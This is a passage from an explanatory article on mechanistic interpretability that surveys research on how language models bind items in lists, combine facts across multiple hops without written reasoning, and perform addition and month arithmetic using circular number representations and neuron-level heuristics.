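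This design can't distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the answer "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the second prompt's answer was "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model output "cod", as one would expect if the patch carried a pointer, because the original prompt had no "cod" to point to. Patching one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, did make it output "cod".

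When Gemma 2 2B was given 20 groups of items, position determined the answer almost alone if it pointed to the first or last group. If it pointed to a group in the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's responses, and many of the other responses came from neighbouring groups. For these middle groups, the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. It used mostly the reflexive mechanism for the first item in a group, mostly the lexical mechanism for the last, and both for an item in between.

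Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise this in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = w₁ N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ [i = l] + w₃ [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights w₂ and w₃ vary with the group. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is larger in the middle of the list. For example, if σ is 0.5, the group next to p gets 14% of the positional score that p gets. If σ is 3, it gets 95%, so position barely distinguishes the correct group from its neighbour.

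The formula's predictions matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from assuming that every group is equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the model depended more on position. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents. A test with two or three pairs would not reveal this weakness, because the model could answer it using position alone.

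## Why can a model know two facts and fail to combine them?

A language model may complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono", yet give a wrong name for "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022. To measure it, researchers ask a model each two-hop question and also the two single questions that make it up. The gap is the share of failures among the questions for which the model knows both facts:

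gap = (two-hop answer wrong, both single answers right) / (both single answers right)

Leaving out questions for which the model lacks a fact separates failures to combine facts from ignorance. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives counts that let us calculate the gap between knowing facts and combining them for two open models on MQuAKE, a collection of questions with two to four hops.

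| Model | Gap, two hops | Gap, three hops | Gap, four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

### Finding the bridge entity too late

An activation passes through each layer of a transformer once. If a model needs many layers to get from "Imagine" to Lennon, few are left to get from Lennon to Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hopping Too Late* that models sometimes find the bridge entity, here Lennon, so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact.

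"Hopping Too Late" tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 82,020 two-hop questions generated from Wikidata, a public database. To find where a model represents John Lennon, the performer of "Imagine", the researchers used Patchscopes, a method that turns an activation into a description. They saved the activation at "Imagine" and pasted it over the activation of a placeholder word at the end of a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation". If the model continued with John Lennon, they counted Lennon as present in the activation.

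When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") around layer 9 of 32, on average. The final answer appeared at the last token of the question around layer 13 or 14. When the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the bridge entity appeared around layer 12. This delay fits the account, but the evidence from the other models was weaker. In Llama 2 7B the delay was only 0.2 layers, and in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

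Back-patching is a more direct test. It takes two runs on the same question:

1. Run the model and save the activation at one position in a later layer.
2. Run it again, but overwrite the activation at the same position in an earlier layer with the saved one, then let the model finish.

Whatever the model had worked out by the later layer now passes again through the earlier layers, which can look up facts. The table shows the share of failed questions that back-patching repaired.

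| Model | Patch at the end of the first hop | Patch at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These rates are generous because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs. Picking the right pair requires knowing the answer, so they don't offer back-patching as a practical way to run a model. With so many attempts, some patches may also have worked only because they disturbed a computation in which the right answer was already a close second. Still, the patches that worked on Llama 2 13B's last token mostly moved activations from upper layers into lower ones, as the account predicts.

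### Do the hops come in order?

If a model derives the answer from the bridge entity, the bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu and colleagues checked this with Patchscopes on questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. Often, the final answer was readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity was at the subject's name. They call this layer-order inversion. In Llama 3 8B, when both were readable, it happened for 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

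The evidence is strongest for long questions in that model. On its four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. But Patchscopes is unreliable in such early layers, where it can produce common names, such as country names, by coincidence. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of descriptions that least resembled the question, the answer still appeared first on average, but by only 0.2 layers under one version of the filter. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared well before the answer on four-hop questions (layer 5.4 against 9.5). On two-hop questions, both models on average followed the order that Biran and colleagues had described.

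Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many candidates at once, at every position, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. The last token can then recall the answer directly from the wording of the question, without waiting for the bridge entity. In simplified form,

P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) × p₁p₂…pₙ + P(direct) × d + other routes

where each p is the chance that one hop succeeds and d is the chance that direct recall does. To take invented numbers, if each hop succeeds 80% of the time, the stepwise route succeeds 64% of the time on two hops and 41% on four. The direct route doesn't multiply errors in this way, so it could matter more as questions get longer.

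One experiment corrupted activations and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting the subject's name, especially on longer questions. The same corruption of early layers did much less damage in Llama 3 8B. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to rely more on direct recall.

On this view, a model that knows all the facts can fail to combine them because its early layers retrieve too little about the later hops when the facts are part of a longer question, or because its deeper attention layers don't boost the answer enough. Liu and colleagues found that the later entities were readable less often in failed cases. This only weakly supports the view, because the right answer should be less readable whenever a model is about to give a wrong one, whatever the reason.

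Back-patching doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, because it could work either by giving a late bridge entity another pass through the layers that store facts or by strengthening early recall of the answer. On both accounts, a model can retrieve a fact when asked for it directly but fail to retrieve it partway through a longer question. Experiments on training give a more specific reason for this failure.

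### Facts the upper layers never learned

Researchers can know exactly which facts a model has seen if they invent all of them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on a random network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts per entity. The training data included all 40,000 facts individually. It also included two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, but these were built from only 95% of the facts. The main experiment used 7.2 questions for each of those facts, or about 274,000. The researchers then tested the model on new two-hop questions built from the 95% and, separately, from the remaining 5%.

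The model fitted its training examples almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of the new questions from the larger group. Its accuracy on these questions kept rising with further training and came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. On questions built from the other 5% of facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

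Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to track how the model changed during grokking. After grokking, the lower layers retrieved the bridge entity, and the layers above layer 5 used it to look up the second fact. Before grokking, the bridge entity was already present at layer 5 but had little effect on the answer, so the model had probably memorised the answer to each two-hop question separately.

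Their explanation for the switch is that two-step lookup needs less storage. Memorising everything takes 40,000 facts plus 274,000 two-hop answers. Two-step lookup takes at most 80,000 entries, with one copy of the facts in the lower layers and another in the upper layers for the second hop. Training included weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights that favours the solution needing less storage. If this explanation is right, more two-hop questions per fact should speed up the switch, because memorising the answers would take more storage. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference.

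The upper layers acquire a copy of a fact only if some training question uses it as a second hop. The 5% of facts that appeared only on their own never got one, which explains the failures. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites an analysis by Johnston and Belrose that reached a similar conclusion: a model often has to learn each fact twice to do two-hop reasoning without writing out the steps. Duplicate copies may be one reason why editing a fact often fails to change the answers that depend on it, since an edit to one layer can leave a copy in another layer unchanged.

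*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the two hops separately, using the same kind of data but adding test questions that paired a fact from the larger group with one from the smaller. A fact counts as practised here if the two-hop training questions were built from its group. The model learned to answer new questions whose second fact was practised, though it learned this later in training when the first fact was not. It stayed near chance whenever the second fact was unpractised.

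They traced this failure to the upper layers, which only have to pass on the answer to a single-fact question because the model has found it by layer 5. A linear map from layer 5's activation predicted the final layer's activation almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had a fact to look up. Training on a single fact therefore teaches the upper layers to output its answer, but not to find that answer from a bridge entity, which links the two facts.

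One remedy is to give the upper layers the same weights as the lower ones, so that facts learned in the lower layers are also available in the upper ones. Zhang and colleagues built such looped models, which pass the signal through the same four layers twice, and tested them on the invented facts and on natural-language questions based on Wikidata.

| Looped model and data | Both facts practised | Only second practised | Only first practised | Neither practised |
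|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-type, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-type, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-type, natural language | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-type, natural language | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The standard model had stayed near chance on the last two columns. Sharing weights clearly helps, but the weight-sharing model's lower scores in those columns suggest that sharing doesn't make every fact equally usable.

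He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also studied looped models in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* and found that better training data can remove most of the wait for grokking. Without such data, their model needed about a million steps to master two-hop questions from the unpractised facts. When they added training questions that used these facts as both first and second hops, it needed 300,000, and the bridge entity was still readable in the middle layers. When the added questions used the facts only as second hops, accuracy also rose after a delay, but the model no longer reached its answers through the correct bridge entity. Two models with similar accuracy curves can therefore compute their answers differently.

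The finished models were then taught 2,000 new facts. A model that had learned the route through the bridge entity could often use a new fact as the first hop straight away. When the new fact was the second hop, the model failed, even though its middle layers contained the right bridge entity. It needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts. So even a looped model does not learn a general rule that it can apply to every new fact.

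### A right answer without a second step

Some models answer two-hop questions that they never practised, but they don't take two steps to do it. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small models only on single facts, such as "a leads to b" and "b leads to c", and the models failed to get from a to c. Lin and colleagues suspected that nothing in training connects b as an output with b as an input. To test this, they took the activation from which a model was about to output b and put it where b would normally appear as an input. The model could not go on to c.

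Their remedy, the identity bridge, adds training examples in which the model sees b and has to output b. With these examples, models in the style of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered unseen two-hop questions almost perfectly in the simplest setting, where each subject had only one first-hop relation. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations per subject rose from one to nine.

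Lin and colleagues conclude that this is mostly not two-step reasoning, although it looks like it. They analysed a one-layer model in which each input token adds a fixed number of points to the score of each possible output. The made-up example below shows how such a model can get the Lennon question right.

| Input | Lennon | Johnny Cash | Ono | June Carter Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
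| "performer" | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| "spouse" | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| "Imagine" + "performer" | 4 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| All three | 0 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

"Imagine" and "performer" together give Lennon, and adding "spouse" gives Ono. But Ono scores highest because "Imagine" directly adds a point to her score, regardless of Lennon's score.

That point comes from the identity bridge. To satisfy both "Lennon leads to Lennon" and "Lennon's spouse is Ono", the row for Lennon has to favour both Lennon and Ono, while the row for "Imagine" has to favour Lennon. Training tends to find weights whose rows share patterns, so the row for "Imagine" also comes to favour Ono. Lin and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that with enough entities this simplified model answers every unseen two-hop question correctly with the identity bridge and none without it.

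The example also suggests why accuracy falls with more relations. If the question could also be about the spouse of the song's producer, "Imagine" would have to add points to that person's score too. Adding fixed points is a poor way to match each spouse to the right relation. GPT-2's accuracy fell in a similar pattern to the simplified model's, so it probably relied on similar direct links. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights improved GPT-2's accuracy on the harder versions. They also brought its activation after "a leads to" closer to its activation for b, as a real intermediate step would require.

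Lin and colleagues also looked for direct links in pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then gave them prompts with the middle relation missing, such as one about the city where a novel was born, instead of its author's birthplace. The probability of the author's birthplace rose most for the questions that the models had newly learned to answer. This is some evidence of direct links, but a model may treat the prompt as a question about the author and could still be taking two steps.

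Direct links make the compositionality gap hard to interpret, because a model that guesses the answer from the subject counts as having combined two facts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could correctly answer the United States, which hosted the 1984 Games, just by associating an American actress with her country. Biran and colleagues tried to remove such cases by asking each question with a part missing. They dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed between 10% and 14% of the questions, depending on the model. The filter can't detect a direct link that is too weak to produce the answer alone but strong enough to change which answer the model gives. In the Dallas example, too, a direct path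 and a path through Texas seemed to work together.

Models score lower when tests rule out shortcuts. According to Lin and colleagues, Sohee Yang and colleagues found only limited evidence that large models can do two-hop reasoning without writing out the steps, after eliminating shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so no training text could have linked the subject of a question about them directly to its answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

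The experiments on small models suggest a reason. A real fact has probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, sometimes as the second step of a longer inference, whereas a fact from fine-tuning has appeared only on its own. If so, models should be better at combining an invented first fact with a real second one than the reverse. Tests on invented facts could then underestimate how well models combine facts they learned in pretraining.

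### How well do recent models do?

Wang and colleagues, summarising earlier studies in 2024, wrote that the compositionality gap was considerable and did not shrink as models grew. More recent models have narrowed it. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions that combine real facts unlikely to occur together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to reply immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

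GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. The table shows results for two models from 2025, with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question).

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

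Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, so missing facts were not the obstacle for that model. If Gemini 3 Pro knew the facts equally well, its compositionality gap with filler was about 40% on two hops and 66% on three. Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4 on the multi-hop questions. Models released in 2026 may well score higher than any of the models tested.

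Users can't switch off the Gemini model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the model's scores.

The size of the gain from filler is surprising, because the numbers contain no information about the question and don't make the network deeper. A later token can still only use what earlier tokens have computed in lower layers. But the numbers do add positions at which the model can look things up in parallel. This could help it find a bridge entity in an earlier layer or recall more candidates, so the gain is compatible with both accounts of failure.

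Other tests by Greenblatt show that the difficulty is in looking up one fact after another. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death. A model can look up both numbers at once because neither lookup depends on the other. When Opus 4.5 had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%.

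Opus 4.5 did far better when the facts were in the prompt. Greenblatt supplied a table of all the possible answers for each hop and repeated the problem several times. The model then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of the four-hop ones. It can therefore follow several hops without writing anything down, as long as it can copy each fact from the prompt instead of recalling it from its weights.

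### Why writing out the bridge entity helps

When a model writes "John Lennon" before it answers, the software feeds those words back in at the first layer. The second lookup can then use every layer of the network, even if the model identified Lennon only in a late layer. In effect, this is a back-patch from the last layer to the first, without having to guess which layers to use.

Writing out the intermediate name also removes the need for a second copy of the fact. The model learned about Ono from texts that contained Lennon's name as ordinary words, so when the name is written out, the lower layers can use the copy they already have. The model also doesn't have to recognise one of its own activations as equivalent to an input, the connection that was missing in Lin and colleagues' small models. Liu and colleagues add that the written name gives later positions more context from which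 to recall the answer. All of these accounts predict an improvement, so observing one doesn't show which account is right.

With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's multi-hop questions, and over 95% even of those with four hops.

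## How do models do arithmetic, and where does the method break?

In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 could usually add two recalled numbers without writing anything down. To do this, a model has to turn each number into an activation, combine the two, and turn the result back into a token. Researchers have studied these steps most closely in models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, using numbers that fit in one token.

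### Numbers as positions on circles

One way to represent numbers would be to place them along a line in order of size. Models do this to some extent, but they also place each number on several circles. On a circle with period T, the positions repeat every T numbers, so a number's position depends only on its remainder after division by T. The coordinates of the number n are

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

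Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses the number 17 as an example. Its positions work out as follows.

| Period T | Remainder of 17 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. The circle with period 100 could distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could turn 17 into 16 or 18. The circle with period 2 separates these neighbours clearly, because 16 and 18 are directly opposite 17 on it.

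Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in the activations. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves of different lengths, and found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because that wave was also large and partly because it suits decimal notation. Their formula for the activation of a number a combines these circles with a straight line:

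h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Kantamneni and Tegmark fit the matrix C to the model's activations. Nine numbers then represent an activation of 4,096 numbers. They call the whole shape a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

Another test was whether GPT-J could add using the line alone. A straight line fitted the main part of the activations for 0 to 99 almost perfectly, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, whereas GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

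The same periods appear in many other models, but a wave in the activations doesn't prove that the model encodes numbers in a usable way. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found these periods in transformers, other kinds of network, older word vectors, and even in how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a stronger period-10 wave than the transformer, yet a linear probe on its activations identified a number's last digit no better than chance. The LSTM's activations for numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the ten groups overlapped. In the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes were nearly perfect on existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

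### The Clock account of addition

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, as when working out what a clock will show in eight hours. On the circle with period 10, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. The total is 504°, which is 144° after one full turn, the position of 4. In coordinates, with α and β for the two angles, the rule is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

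In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues had proposed this "Clock" method for small transformers trained only to add numbers and give the remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that general language models use it for ordinary addition. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, they describe four stages:

1. The activations at the two number tokens represent a and b as helices.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last position.
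3. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b.
4. The MLP layers from 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. To check whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the helix formula's approximation of the activation for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real activation. An approximation that kept only the nine directions along which the activations varied most raised it by 6.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

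The evidence for the third stage is less complete. At the last position, the helix for a + b fitted the activations well, and at some layers it fitted them better than the 27 directions of greatest variation did. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step where the MLP layers combine two helices into one, and the trigonometric rule is their guess at how the layers do this. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They suspect that Llama uses modified or additional methods because it has gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed separately from its input.

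GPT-J's mistakes fit the idea of circles. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the model's final scores, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high scores. A failure to carry doesn't seem to be the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

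### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 into February. Although models arrange the months in a circle, Llama doesn't find the answer by moving halfway around it.

The researchers first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs. At the last position, just before the MLP at layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number of months to add from one prompt into another changed the answer as expected in at least 93% of tests. Immediately after that MLP, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, while swapping the result worked 85% of the time. Weekdays, hours and ordinary addition all showed the same change at layer 18. But the researchers couldn't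 reliably read a circle of months or weekdays at the last position until layers 22–25. The month circle at the word "August" may identify the month, but the addition doesn't seem to use it.

The circles at layer 18 have the decimal periods found in ordinary addition. For 6 + 8, three of them give

- period 2: 0 + 0 = 0
- period 5: 1 + 3 = 4
- period 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

These three results fit 4, 14 and 24 equally well, so the model needs a longer period to pick out 14.

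If prompts about months and ordinary sums share this step, their results should be interchangeable. Feucht and colleagues patched the result of "6 + 8 =" into prompts about months at layer 18, and expected the model to answer "February" whatever the prompt asked. Such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.

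They also patched in the other direction, from months prompts into unrelated sums. The result from "six months after August" made the model output 14. This patch never made the model output a month. Months prompts with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but produced different numbers when patched into a sum. Layer 18 therefore seems to pass on the total before the model converts it to a month. Sometimes the model answered 114 instead of 14, possibly because it doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit when working with months. Feucht and colleagues counted these answers as correct.

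### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons at layer 18 that write the sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP, and tested them by setting their activations to zero. The table shows accuracy for questions that add up to one full cycle, and for sums of numbers from 1 to 100. The unmodified model's scores differ slightly from those in their main tests.

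| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 active at layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks, but they don't do the arithmetic alone. All the other layers stayed active in these tests, and accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28. When they were the only active neurons in layer 18, most of the new addition errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the search may have missed some neurons with long periods.

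The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with its own period, and the neurons' contributions add up to an arrow that points towards the right position. In 17 of the 28 neurons, on prompts about hours, one of the two readings depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. One neuron's first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Multiplying the two readings combines the starting time with the number of hours, much like the products in the trigonometric rule.

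Two of the neurons handle odd and even totals. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero on prompts about months, the model gave more probability to the months next to the correct one. This supports the idea that the short periods help separate neighbouring numbers.

Steering gave weaker evidence. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the circles on ordinary sums, then used the probes to change the total on other prompts. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, it largely failed on "three months after January". They suggest that the circles at layer 18 may not be enough to override what later layers do. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

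The results for weekdays are also less consistent than those for months. The patches worked best if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Right sum, wrong month

On questions that add at most one full cycle, Llama 3.1 8B is right 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Most of the errors occur when the answer wraps past the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". The next table covers questions that add at most two cycles, grouped by the total before it is converted to a month, weekday or hour. For months, the three columns are totals up to 12, from 13 to 24, and from 25 to 36.

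| Task | Total within the first cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

If the model moved around a circle of twelve months, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". The drop in accuracy is therefore further evidence that the model uses ordinary addition, where 11 + 4 gives 15, which it must then convert into March. A user who tried only questions that stay within the year would see perfect accuracy and have no reason to suspect a problem.

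Many of the errors seem to arise when the model converts the total into a month. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from prompts about months into ordinary sums, the correct total appeared in 63% of interventions, including on prompts that the model answered wrongly. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model can reach the correct total of 30 and still fail to name June. Someone who sees only the answer could wrongly conclude that the model can't add.

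Llama also does poorly on questions like "What is (a + b) mod 12?", which ask for the remainder after division by 12. It does better on the months questions, even when the totals cover the same range, which suggests that it doesn't convert totals to months with a general method for finding remainders. A memorised list linking totals to months would fit the pattern, since large totals presumably come up less often in training, but Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works. They also left out questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July".

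### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started with individual neurons rather than how models encode numbers. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. In their account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. They call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

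The paper's main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. The made-up scores below show how a few rules like this one can pick out the right answer.

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result ends in 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
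| Result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

No single rule identifies 158. If the third neuron failed to respond, 158 and 168 would tie, and the model could easily be off by 10.

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce correct arithmetic answers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule, such as one based on the range of the result or whether the first number is even. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. The model still got many of the affected prompts right because each answer also depends on other rules.

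The prompts the model got wrong matched more rule neurons, on average, than those it got right, so the failures don't seem to come from having too few rules. But the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the failed prompts. Some neurons don't respond to every input their rule should cover. For example, a neuron for even first numbers might be inactive when the first number is 226.

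Nikankin and colleagues also examined versions of Pythia 6.9B saved during training and found that the model built up its final set of rules gradually. In every version they tested, starting with the earliest that was good at arithmetic, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. They found no sign that the model had first used another method and later replaced it.

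### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar split between two paths in their attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

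The graph has no separate step for carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15. The tens digit comes from the estimate, which doesn't have to be exact. If the model chose the number ending in 5 nearest to its estimate, any estimate between 90 and 100 would give 95, but an estimate of 89 would give 85, with the last digit again right and the tens digit wrong.

The last-digit feature for "6 + 9" is also active in texts that don't look like sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998. The "6 + 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes started at minute 6 and so would end at minute 45.

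### Do the three accounts conflict?

These accounts mostly describe the same kind of computation at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 a heuristic, Lindsey and colleagues would call it part of the last-digit path, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads from the period-10 circle. Similarly, the long-period circles and the straight line can supply the estimate of the answer's size. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular features but consider them only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together.

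The accounts disagree about how systematic the computation is. The Clock rule would work the same way for every pair of numbers, whereas a bag of heuristics can have gaps anywhere. The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B falls between the two. The 28 neurons form orderly groups that add up to the right position on each circle, but each neuron also works like a simple heuristic, and the fit to the Clock is weaker than in GPT-J. The accounts also come from different models and tasks, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between those models and tasks.

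Longer numbers are a harder test, since a general procedure for addition should work for any number of digits. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning on arithmetic. The last digits of the two inputs were readable from its activations, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Improving how the model encoded numbers internally did not stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits than those in training.

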